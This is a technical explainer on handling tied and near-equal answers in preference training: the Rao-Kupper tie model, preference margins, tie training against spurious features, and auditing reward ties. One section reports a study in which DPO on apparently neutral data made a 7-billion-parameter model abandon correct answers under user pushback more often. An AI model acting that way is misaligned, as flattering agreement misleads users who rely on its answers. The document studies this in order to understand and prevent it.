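|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 67% | 30% |

With these formulas, Liu, Ge and Zhu calculated how forced labels affect a reward model. They assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin whenever they see a tie. In the example, annotators then choose the better answer 47.5% + 41.5%/2 = 68.3% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices learns a gap of log(0.683/0.317), or about 0.77, instead of the true gap of 1. The error is never more than log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 when θ is 3. Coin flips therefore make gaps too small but, with enough data, never reverse a ranking, although annotators who break ties by habit can reverse one.

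They tested a correction for this shrinkage on HH-RLHF, and it raised the accuracy of a very small language model from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction won 54% to 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO. These gains are weak evidence about human ties, because the dataset contains no recorded ties and language models judged the answers.

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of generated videos and could answer "tie" separately for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model assigned sizeable reward gaps to many tied pairs. A Rao-Kupper model with θ = 5 kept the gap near zero for most ties and large for clear wins. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss and the same θ for another video reward model.

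A tie label helps only if it records a judgement that the answers are equal. In *SoliReward* (2025), annotators marked videos one at a time, for example for deformed bodies, so two videos that both failed could be bad to very different degrees. Adding 150,000 such pairs as ties lowered the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained generator's videos.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) argues that a reward model does not need to predict ties, since reinforcement learning uses only its scores, and that the Rao-Kupper model adds a setting to tune. A simpler method counts a tie as half a win for each side, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes for chatbot rankings. In a Bradley-Terry loss, this pulls the gap between the two scores towards zero without an extra setting, much as balanced labels on tied pairs do.

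Chen and colleagues put both tie models into DPO. The loss is the negative logarithm of the winning probability for a pair with a winner, and of the tie probability for a tied pair. The tie loss is lowest when the reward gap is zero, which means the policy keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between the two answers. The table shows results on held-out translations with β = 0.1, with pairs classified as clear or tied by the Rao-Kupper rule.

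| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Near-ties recognised | Standard deviation of gap on near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, near-ties added with forced labels | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, near-ties added as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

Forced labels on near-ties made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarisation. With either tie model, DPO performed about as well as with clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the reference policy. Automatic measures defined quality throughout, so a "tie" means nearly equal scores, and human readers might still have preferred one output.

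### Margins treat strong preferences differently

Developers can also record how strong a preference is. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that standard methods apply the same sensitivity to every label, so a slight preference counts as much as a decisive one. A margin method changes the loss to −log σ(d − m), where d is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers and m is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, a pair with a gap of 1 gets an update weight of 0.5, instead of 0.27 without the margin.

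In an early example, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) derived margins for Meta's reward model from annotators' ratings. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin improved accuracy on helpfulness, especially for answers that were easier to tell apart.

The Rao-Kupper loss for a pair with a winner is also a margin loss, with the same margin, log θ, for every such pair. Both a margin loss and a tie model push the rewards of clear pairs further apart, but only the tie model also pulls the rewards of tied answers together.

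Ratings of preference strength can be inconsistent, because one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement between annotators to measure strength, which raised accuracy on an outside benchmark by 3 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Response time was a poor measure. Even random strengths beat the main baseline on familiar data, though not on the outside benchmark. A gain on familiar data alone is therefore weak evidence that the strengths are informative.

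Chittepu and colleagues ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, their method uses the current gap between C and D as the margin for A and B. They tested "iterative" sampling, which matches every preference with two weaker ones so that slight preferences count as much as strong ones, and random sampling, in which strong preferences appear more often. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models, and scored its output with a larger reward model.

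| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margins from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Preference over preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Preference over preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The researchers broke accuracy down by the size of the score gap and found that the iterative version was better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones. It had the highest overall accuracy but did not write the best answers. Its accuracy rose slightly when the researchers replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, so the gain probably came from the sampling. A developer who selects a reward model by overall accuracy could therefore favor one that fits weak preferences at the expense of strong ones.

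### Sycophancy from data that never mentions it

Preference labels can also teach a behaviour in which the two answers don't appear to differ. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

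In this study, "neutral" means only that no training example openly shows an assistant giving up a correct answer under pressure. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers complied. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a stance the user took. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

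The paired answers differed in quality. In the half of the data that caused most of the effect, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The method relies on that difference, so the study does not show that near-equal pairs transmit sycophancy.

The likely mechanism follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Let p_C be the probability that the large model writes an answer, and p_R the probability that the small one does. Given two answers, the odds that y₁ is the chosen one are

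[p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)] / [p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂)]

The reward that best fits these labels is log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), so it favours whatever the large model writes more often than the small one does. The large model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

Blank and colleagues trained students on 15 other pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The student gave in 35% of the time with the original two teachers and 0.6% of the time with the labels reversed. Training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters. Removing the 60,000 most suspect examples did not help, which suggests the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

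Reversing the labels also reversed which answer was better, and larger models tended to be both more capable and more sycophantic. Researchers could separate the effects of capability and sycophancy by pairing equally good answers from models that differ in sycophancy.

### Drop the pair, force a label or record the tie

Dropping near-equal pairs is common. Chen and colleagues report that for Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which the chosen answer was rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those in which the two answers were similar. This works well with ordinary DPO, but it wastes paid judgements, and the policy may become highly confident about ties it was not trained on.

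Forcing annotators to choose between two answers keeps weak but real preferences in the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that annotators could often see a difference between two videos to which they had given the same score. But the dataset then no longer distinguishes a weak preference from a random choice or a habit. If the labels are random, reward gaps shrink, and if they follow a habit, the reward model learns the habit.

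Recording a tie shows that the annotator saw no difference, but loses any slight preference. It also requires annotators to distinguish "equally good" from "both bad" and "cannot tell". An annotator who sees patches A and B to the calendar program pass every test might record a tie. A tie model would then learn to score them equally, although only patch A gives the right answer in 2028.

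## Can training on tied pairs improve behaviour under distribution shift?

Developers who discard pairs of near-equal answers may be losing useful training data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose training on such pairs deliberately. A model trained on preferences often learns to favour features that merely accompany good answers, such as length, and it misjudges answers when that correlation no longer holds. If two answers are equally good but differ in length, training the model to prefer neither should weaken its preference for length.

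The answers in a training pair have to tie in true value as well as in reward. For the calendar program, a suitable pair would be two versions of patch A, one compact and one with long variable names and comments. If training on such pairs stopped the model from favouring short code, it would have one less reason to prefer patch B's list of special years.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

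Moya and colleagues call a feature causal if it determines how good an answer is, and spurious if it only goes with good answers in training. They analyse DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. With one feature of each kind, the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected answer is

gap = β(θ_c c + θ_s s)

Here c and s are the chosen answer's causal and spurious features minus the rejected answer's. The weights θ_c and θ_s measure how far training has moved the policy from the reference policy.

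Each pair pushes the weights with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), which is close to ½ − gap/4 when the gap is small. The weights settle where these pushes cancel on average:

V_c θ_c + V_cs θ_s = 2μ_c / β

V_cs θ_c + V_s θ_s = 2μ_s / β

The means μ_c and μ_s are the averages of c and s. The second moments V_c, V_s and V_cs are the averages of c², s² and c × s. Solving for the spurious weight gives

θ_s = (2/β) × (V_c μ_s − V_cs μ_c) / (V_c V_s − V_cs²)

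Moya and colleagues call the first term in the numerator mean spurious bias. It is non-zero when chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average. They call the second term correlation leakage, because it comes from the correlation between the two features.

Suppose that β = 1, V_c = 2, V_s = V_cs = 1, μ_c = 0.1 and μ_s = 0.08. The denominator is 1, so the spurious weight is 2 × (0.16 − 0.10) = 0.12 and the causal weight is 2 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.04. The policy's weight on the spurious feature is therefore three times its weight on the causal one. If a better answer has one more unit of the causal feature and one less unit of the spurious feature than a worse answer, its reward is 0.08 lower.

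More data from the same source would not help, because it would only give more exact estimates of the same means and second moments. Moya and colleagues bound the loss of performance in deployment by two terms, one that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons and one that does not depend on that number. The spurious weight does no harm as long as the correlations stay as they were in training.

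### Why the loss is lowest at indifference

In tie training, a developer adds pairs of equally good responses to the ordinary comparisons and either picks the "winner" of each pair at random or includes the pair twice with opposite labels. The loss function stays the same. Random labels on near-equal pairs normally count as noise that shrinks reward gaps, but tie training uses them to shrink those gaps deliberately.

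If the model's reward gap on a tied pair is m, the average loss over the two labels is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This average loss is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.81 when m is 1 and 1.55 when m is 3. A model with a gap of 3 has a loss of 0.05 when the label matches its preference and 3.05 when it doesn't. Compared with indifference, its loss is 0.64 lower half the time and 2.36 higher the other half. The slope of the average loss is ½ tanh(m/2), which is zero only at m = 0.

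The causal features of a tied pair match, so the gap is βθ_s s. Training can reduce it only by shrinking the spurious weight, so ties act like a penalty on that weight alone. Making a share t of the pairs ties multiplies all the means and second moments by 1 − t, then adds t × v to V_s, where v is the average squared spurious difference within the ties. The table applies this to the example, and its last column assumes that the spurious mean changes from 0.08 to −0.08 in use.

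| Training data | Causal weight | Spurious weight | Average gap in training | Average gap after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.0136 | −0.0056 |
| 30% ties, v = 1 | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.0119 | 0.0016 |
| 30% ties, v = 4 | 0.086 | 0.027 | 0.0108 | 0.0065 |

Once the correlation reverses, the policy trained with ties prefers the better answer on average, while the one trained without them prefers the worse answer. Including ties slightly reduces the gap in training and raises the causal weight towards 0.1, the value it would have without the spurious feature.

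In this example, ties divide the spurious weight by 1 + 2v × t/(1 − t). With v = 4, a 10% share of ties reduces the weight from 0.12 to 0.064, a 30% share to 0.027 and a 50% share to 0.013, so adding ties has the largest effect when there are few of them.

With several spurious features, the proof needs an extra condition on how the ties interact with the ordinary data, and it guarantees only that a weighted total falls, not that each weight does. Ties also penalize only features that differ within the tied pairs, so if no tied pair differs in flattery, the ties provide no direct evidence against it.

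### Does spurious weight arise "generically"?

According to Moya and colleagues' first theorem, if the spurious mean or the correlation is non-zero, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero too. Here "generically" means that the weight is zero only when the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly, and such cases have zero volume in the space of all possible means and second moments.

If only the spurious mean in the example changes, from 0.08 to 0.05, the spurious weight becomes 2 × (0.10 − 0.10) = 0 and the causal weight becomes 0.1, even though chosen answers still have more of the spurious feature and the two features are still correlated.

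This is what normally happens when people judge by the causal feature alone. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 0.1 on the causal feature and none on the spurious one. For small gaps, the average causal difference between chosen and rejected answers is ½ × 0.1 × V_c = 0.1, and the average spurious difference is ½ × 0.1 × V_cs = 0.05, the value that cancels. The result doesn't depend on the small-gap approximation, because with unlimited data a correctly specified Bradley-Terry fit recovers the weights that produced the labels, unless the features are perfectly correlated.

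The theorem is correct, but it treats the means and second moments as if they could vary independently, when the way people choose links them. Squares also have zero volume among rectangles, and plenty of things are square. In the original example, correlation with the causal feature explains 0.05 of the spurious mean. The remaining 0.03 must come from somewhere else, and real data offer several sources:

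- Annotators respond to the spurious feature itself, as when they have a habit of choosing the longer answer. This violates the paper's own assumption that changing only spurious features leaves preferences unchanged.
- The model's causal features measure quality imperfectly, so the spurious feature adds real information about which answer is better.
- True value is not a weighted sum of the causal features, and the spurious feature happens to track the part that the sum misses.
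- The causal and spurious features always vary together, so the comparisons cannot separate them.
- Training stops early. With a spurious mean of 0.05, the first update still raises the spurious weight, and only later updates bring it back to zero.

The paper's appendices contain several of these cases. In the main description of the linear experiments, the simulated annotator's choices depend directly on the spurious features. In a separate test, the annotator's choices depended only on causal features, and the spurious weight rose and then drifted down, but ended above the predicted value. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to gaps too large for their approximation. Incomplete training could also contribute, because the exact optimum for unlimited data has no spurious weight.

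Another linear experiment is harder to explain. Under its listed settings, the labels also depend only on causal features, yet accuracy settled slightly below chance when the spurious features changed sign. The cause may be a setting found only in the released code, such as a direct link between the spurious features and the labels.

In the neural network experiment, the causal features are poor measures of quality. Each of the ten equals the answer's hidden quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. By the listed settings, a shortcut feature equals six times the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging the ten causal features estimates quality with an error of about 0.32, while dividing the shortcut by six gives an error of about 0.025, so relying on the shortcut makes good use of the training data.

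The appendices also include a small reward model example in which one causal feature and the spurious feature are always equal. The comparisons then determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 0.1, and training that starts from zero gives each weight 0.05. This is a simple case of underspecification, and the theorem's formula does not apply because its denominator is zero.

### What happened in neural networks and a language model

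Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on features that a fixed random network had scrambled to hide which were spurious, then tested it with the spurious correlations reversed. Without ties, accuracy stayed near 25%, well below chance, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with the larger training sets, but with few pairs the ties made little difference. Ties did not reduce accuracy under the original correlations.

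In the language model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose the better of two hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, did not affect value but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training. Any one of these seven was almost enough to identify the better hotel in training, whereas the causal details had to be combined correctly.

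The researchers trained with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with or without added ties that made up 30% of the total. In each tie, the two hotels had nearly equal true value and the label was random. "Informative" ties gave one hotel the best spurious details and the other the worst. In "uninformative" ties, the spurious details followed true value, so they differed little between the two hotels.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
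|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models in the last two rows trained on the same number of ties, so extra data alone cannot explain the difference between them. When the correlation was removed, however, uninformative ties helped almost as much as informative ones. Moya and colleagues suggest that random labels on near-equal hotels act as a weak general regulariser. The strong contrast in spurious details mattered mainly when the correlation was reversed.

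The model in the last row did four points better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. A model that ignored the spurious details should do about equally well in both cases, so this one may have learned a slight preference for hotels whose spurious details look worse.

In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the data were ties. About half of this gain came from the first 10% of ties, which matches the diminishing returns in the worked example.

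These results come from a small model and synthetic data with an almost perfect correlation. The tied pairs also differed in the same details that the tests later changed. Moya and colleagues argue that ties can reduce reliance on spurious features that nobody has identified, as long as some tied pairs differ in those features. This follows from the theory, but none of these experiments tests it.

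### Choosing the most useful ties

A model learns nothing from a tied pair if it is already indifferent between the two options. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which ties a developer should add when they can add only a limited number. They measure reliance on spurious features by the spurious energy, the average of (θ_s s)² over the training pairs. In the worked example, it falls from 0.0144 without ties to 0.0007 with 30% ties of variance 4.

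The influence of a tie is the amount by which adding it with a small weight would lower this energy:

influence = (β / 2N) × tanh(m/2) × alignment

N is the number of ordinary comparisons and m is the model's reward gap on the tie. The tanh factor measures the strength of the tie's push on the weights. The alignment measures whether that push opposes the model's current reliance on spurious features, after ordinary training has readjusted the other weights. When several spurious features are correlated, the alignment can have the wrong sign, in which case the tie increases the energy.

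Moya and colleagues retrained a linear model with each tie added separately. The predicted influences had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign 99.8% of the time, including for every tie predicted to be harmful.

Calculating influence for a large model takes a lot of compute, because it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. A simpler rule picks the ties with the largest absolute reward gap, m, where the model most confidently prefers one answer. This requires only running the model and the reference policy on each answer. If the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the training data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 is about three times as useful as one with a gap of 1, and about twelve times as useful as one with a gap of 0.5.

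The spurious weights in a neural network can't be read off directly, so the researchers measure counterfactual energy instead of spurious energy. They take held-out answers, change only the spurious attributes, and average the squared reward gap between the original and changed versions. A model that ignores these attributes scores zero. Pairs like these can also serve as an audit.

They tested the selection rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. One was a new hotel task with a weaker correlation. The other used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, in which the safe answer was always preferred and usually contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie in this second task paired a safe answer with the same answer without its diamonds. Each model trained on 5,000 ordinary comparisons plus ties from a pool of 2,000.

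| Ties added | Hotels, correlation reversed | Hotels, correlation removed | Hotels, energy | Emojis, correlation removed | Emojis, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | 27.4 | 71.1% | 20.7 |
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 5.1 | 77.5% | 5.2 |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 1.4 | 81.3% | 2.1 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 0.5 | 84.0% | 0.7 |

When the emoji correlation was reversed, training on the 500 ties with the largest gaps gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties. The low-compute rule did about as well as estimated influence on the hotel data and better on the emoji data. The test with the correlation removed is an important check, because a model that had merely reversed its shortcut would do well when the correlation was reversed but not when it was removed.

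In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the advantage of selection was even greater on hotels. Accuracy under reversal was 12.7% without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with the 500 ties that had the largest gaps.

These results come from models that trained on the ordinary comparisons and the ties together from the start. Adding the ties only after training on the comparisons worked better with few ties and worse with many. With the 100 hotel ties with the largest gaps, a model trained this way reached 67.3% accuracy under reversal, compared with 55.9% for a model trained on everything together. With all 2,000 hotel ties, it reached 86.9% with the correlation removed, but its counterfactual energy was 32.7, higher than before it trained on any ties. The extra training may have raised the energy by widening all the model's reward gaps, since the energy is not adjusted for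 their overall size. Either way, a developer who measured only accuracy would have overestimated how far the model had stopped using the spurious details.

Removing a shortcut can also reduce accuracy on data where the shortcut still works. Accuracy on the original emoji data fell from 96.1% to 92.6% when training included the full pool of ties.

### Other ways to use answers that should score equally

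RRM, a 2025 method for training robust reward models, makes neutral pairs without knowing which features are spurious. As Moya and colleagues describe it, the method takes two answers written for other prompts and treats them as equally good answers to the given prompt. If the prompt is the bug report about February, a short pancake recipe and a long letter to a landlord are equally useless. Training the reward model to score them equally should weaken a preference for length.

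Moya and colleagues object that the two responses generally differ in causal features as well. If the recipe is accurate and the letter is full of mistakes, the neutral pair also lowers the weight on accuracy. Their theory assumes that causal features match, so it does not cover such pairs, and they did not test RRM's ties against their own. RRM is easier to apply at scale than rewriting a single answer, which gives a cleaner tie but requires some idea of what to change.

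*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewritten answers but does not train on them as ties. The method rewrites only surface features of the chosen answer, such as its formatting or tone, and measures how much its reward gap over the rejected answer changes. A large change suggests that the model prefers the chosen answer partly for its surface, so the method gives that comparison less weight. For example, if the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5. The method also adds a penalty if the rewritten answer scores below the rejected one.

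A balanced tie pushes an existing spurious preference towards zero, while *DynaCF* reduces the influence of comparisons that might strengthen it. The evidence for *DynaCF* is more realistic because its reward models were trained on an existing preference dataset and tested on standard benchmarks. On the hard part of one benchmark, where surface cues are least reliable, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But measuring sensitivity only once, before training, gave worse overall results than ordinary training.

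### Objections: changing the data and recognising equality

In an online discussion of tie training, one reader objected that the method merely changes the dataset to weaken the spurious correlation, which "seems somewhat like cheating". One of the researchers agreed that it changes the dataset, but said the change is especially easy to make. Nobody has to name or measure the spurious feature, because random labels make it useless for predicting the winner of a tied pair.

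An alternative is to collect pairs in which the better answer has less of the spurious feature, but this works only for features that someone has identified. It can also overcorrect. Once the model gives the feature no weight, a balanced tie stops pushing against it, but one of these pairs still pushes with a strength of 0.5, so the model may learn to penalise the feature.

An alternative is to examine near-equal answers more closely and label the slightly better one. The researchers argue that this takes more work and is riskier, because a judge's habits are most likely to determine the label in close calls.

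The same reader raised a more serious objection, asking how the method would help with the correlation between "this looks good to a fallible human judge" and "this is good". The researcher replied that training on ties between equally good answers that differ in how good they look would reduce the weight on appearance, but conceded that tie training does not help anyone find such answers. Tie training addresses goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, but does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

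The reader then described a more realistic case, in which a quick judgement correlates with true value at 0.8, a careful one correlates at 0.95, and both tend to err in the same direction. A developer could collect pairs of answers that tie under careful judgement but seem unequal at a glance. The researcher agreed that training on them would reduce the model's reliance on quick judgement but could not make the model more accurate than careful judgement. The reader wanted to see a real test before drawing conclusions.

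The worked example shows how a judge's bias would carry over into the learned weights. Suppose the judge treats one unit of the spurious feature as equal to half a unit of the causal one. It will then call two answers tied when one has an extra unit of the spurious feature but half a unit less of the causal feature. If 30% of pairs are such ties and v = 4, the spurious weight falls from 0.12 to 0.055, compared with 0.027 under an accurate judge. Adding more of these ties would push the ratio of spurious to causal weight towards the one half that the judge uses.

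Small random errors are less damaging. In a linear test by Moya and colleagues, the spurious weights still fell sharply when the causal features of the "tied" answers differed slightly, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious features.

Developers could collect ties with little extra work by keeping the pairs that annotators already mark as equal. They could also have a language model rewrite an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and ask annotators to confirm this. In both cases, the annotators must be able to see every difference that matters. If they mistake patches A and B for equals, tie training weakens whatever preference the model had for the general repair.

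## Can reward ties be detected and audited before deployment?

Tie training relies on people to recognise equally good answers, but an audit before deployment has to find answers that earn equal reward, whether or not they are equally good. The audit involves three tasks, and existing methods handle some of them much better than others.

| Task | What it takes | State of the art |
|---|---|---|
| Find options with equal or nearly equal reward | Scoring the options and subtracting | Solved for any outputs the auditor has in hand |
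| Find tied options that behave differently | Running or comparing them on further inputs | Often feasible for code, much harder for prose and long tasks |
| Predict which difference will matter in use | Knowledge of future conditions and of what the designers want | Unsolved in general |

The scores immediately show that patches A and B for the calendar program both earn 1. Running them on more years shows that they differ in 2028. Nothing in the rewards or the code shows whether anyone will still use the program by then.

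### A procedure for auditing ties

The procedure below is a synthesis. Researchers have tested methods for the separate steps, but the sequence as a whole has no track record.

1. Sample several outputs for each prompt from the policy that is about to go into use. Sixteen outputs make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs.
2. Score every output and calculate the reward gap for each pair.
3. Set a threshold from the reward model's error, and mark pairs with a smaller gap as near-ties. With pass/fail rewards, mark exact ties.
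4. Group the tied outputs by what they do, ignoring differences in wording or layout.
5. Test one or more outputs from each group under changed conditions, such as new inputs, missing tools or a different user.
6. Send people the differences that the tests cannot judge, along with a random sample of the pairs that seemed identical.

Step 3 requires the error of the gap rather than the error of a single score. Banerjee and colleagues found a spread among ten scores for one answer, but part of it may come from constants that do not affect rankings. The auditor should therefore calculate the gap under each model, then measure how much the gaps vary.

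If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.71. A gap below about 1.2 is then too small to show, at 95% confidence, which answer is better. Near-ties still need testing because, when β is small, training can turn such a gap into a firm preference even though it may be pure noise.

Two answers can also tie only because their scores are averaged. Suppose half of readers would give a blunt answer 10 points and the other half 0, while everyone would give a bland answer 5. Both answers average 5, but no reader would score them equally. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a distribution. A small network attached to a frozen language model turns random noise into a reward in several steps, and repeated runs give a range of rewards for one answer.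 The distributions had more separate peaks where human annotators disagreed more.

An auditor could compare a gap with this range, with two cautions. When the training data contain only comparisons, the method sets the preferred answer's target exactly one point above the other's, however close the comparison was. The range also comes from a single model, so it can miss an error that the model makes every time.

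Language models that act as judges produce many exact ties because they rate on coarse scales. Malik and colleagues found that judges rating answers from 1 to 10 tended to give several of the four candidates the same rating. Repeating the rating can separate them. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, treat a judge's rating as random, and estimate the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 by averaging over all pairs of sampled ratings:

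P(1 beats 2) ≈ average of σ(sᵢ − tⱼ)

Here sᵢ and tⱼ are the ratings of the two answers. If answer 1 gets 7, 7 and 8 and answer 2 gets 7, 8 and 8, answer 2 wins with an estimated probability of 58%. Rating 16 answers three times each takes 48 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair once takes 120. But Song and colleagues dropped comparisons with only a slight preference from their training data, so an auditor should check such a judge on near-ties before relying on it for them.

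### The procedure applied to the two patches

Suppose the coding model writes 16 patches for the bug report. Ten are general repairs like patch A, two list special years like patch B, and four fail the tests. The 12 passing patches make 66 pairs tied at 1, and the four failures make 6 pairs tied at 0, so 72 of the 120 pairs are exact ties. Running the 12 passing patches on further years splits them into two groups, which leaves a reviewer one difference to examine instead of 66 pairs to read.

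Random tests are more likely to reveal the difference between two patches when the patches disagree more often. Patches A and B give different answers for 24 of the 100 years from 2025 to 2124, so testing ten random years from that range has a 94% chance of exposing the difference. The patch that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year disagrees with patch A only in 2100, and testing ten random years has about a 10% chance of exposing that. A tester who knows that calendars have special rules for century years would try 2100 first.

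Patch B also has to appear in the sample. If the policy submits it 10% of the time, a sample of 16 outputs has an 81% chance of including it. At 1%, the chance is 15%. Drawing more samples helps, as does asking the model for different solutions to the same task.

When the two groups of programs disagree about February 2028, the auditor can check a calendar to see which is right. This audit is unusually easy because the outputs are short programs, the changed condition is a number, and everybody agrees on the correct answer. A long research task or a letter of advice has none of these advantages. To group those outputs, a person or another model must decide which differences count as differences in behaviour, and that judgement can omit the same things as the reward.

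### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor tests 3,000 independent tied pairs under changed conditions and finds no failures, where a failure is a pair whose options turn out to differ in true value. If the real failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^3000

This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of pairs.

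Pairs from the same prompt may not be independent, because they share its wording, its tests and often its flaws. Twenty-five prompts with 16 outputs each also make 3,000 pairs, but if all the pairs for a prompt pass or fail together, the auditor has only 25 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 11%. Taking one pair from each of 3,000 prompts avoids the problem.

The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the test cases. If no situation is more than W times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most W times the limit. For W = 10, that is about 1%. If a situation occurs in use but could never have come up in the tests, like the lava in the robot example, the tests place no limit on the failure rate in use.

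The audit may also miss failures among the pairs it tests. If it catches a fraction d of these failures, the limit becomes 0.1% divided by d. The auditor can estimate d by planting known faults. If the audit finds 45 of 50 planted special-case patches, its detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. This estimate does not apply to kinds of fault that the auditor did not plant.

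### How well do reward models recognise equal answers?

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 is the best-known test of whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts by hand, with help from AI models, and checked the answers manually. The score combines accuracy, meaning that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, with the comparison of reward gaps described earlier.

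*RewardBench 2* reported scores from 67.2 to 90.6 for the top models on its leaderboard. *VERA* (2026), a study of language model judges, still listed the two highest scores as published reference results in October 2026. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested several training methods on very small models.

| Reward model | Ties score |
|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 |
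| LMUnit, based on Qwen2.5 72B | 90.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters | 4 to 13 |

With 102 prompts, a score near 90 has a standard error of roughly three points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. Some later scores can't be compared with these. *VERA* counts how often a judge selects a right answer, ignoring the size of the gaps, and warns readers not to compare the two measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, which collects results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. About 2% of the results there are fractions, which record exact ties in a model's scores.

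Training data can matter as much as size. A reward model that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on Ties when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both. For most of their other small base models, combining the datasets added only a few points.

A high Ties score is useful evidence that a reward model will not train a policy to prefer "red" to "green", but it is no evidence about patches A and B, because the benchmark defines in advance which answers are equally good and includes none that look equal and later diverge.

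Judges allowed to answer "tie" still make many mistakes. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers preferences about text, images, video and audio, the best model reached 66.5% accuracy when "tie" was one of three possible verdicts. The study's reward model scored 65.4% in this setting and 73.7% when the researchers removed the tied examples. Part of this gap is expected because random guessing is right half the time with two options and a third with three.

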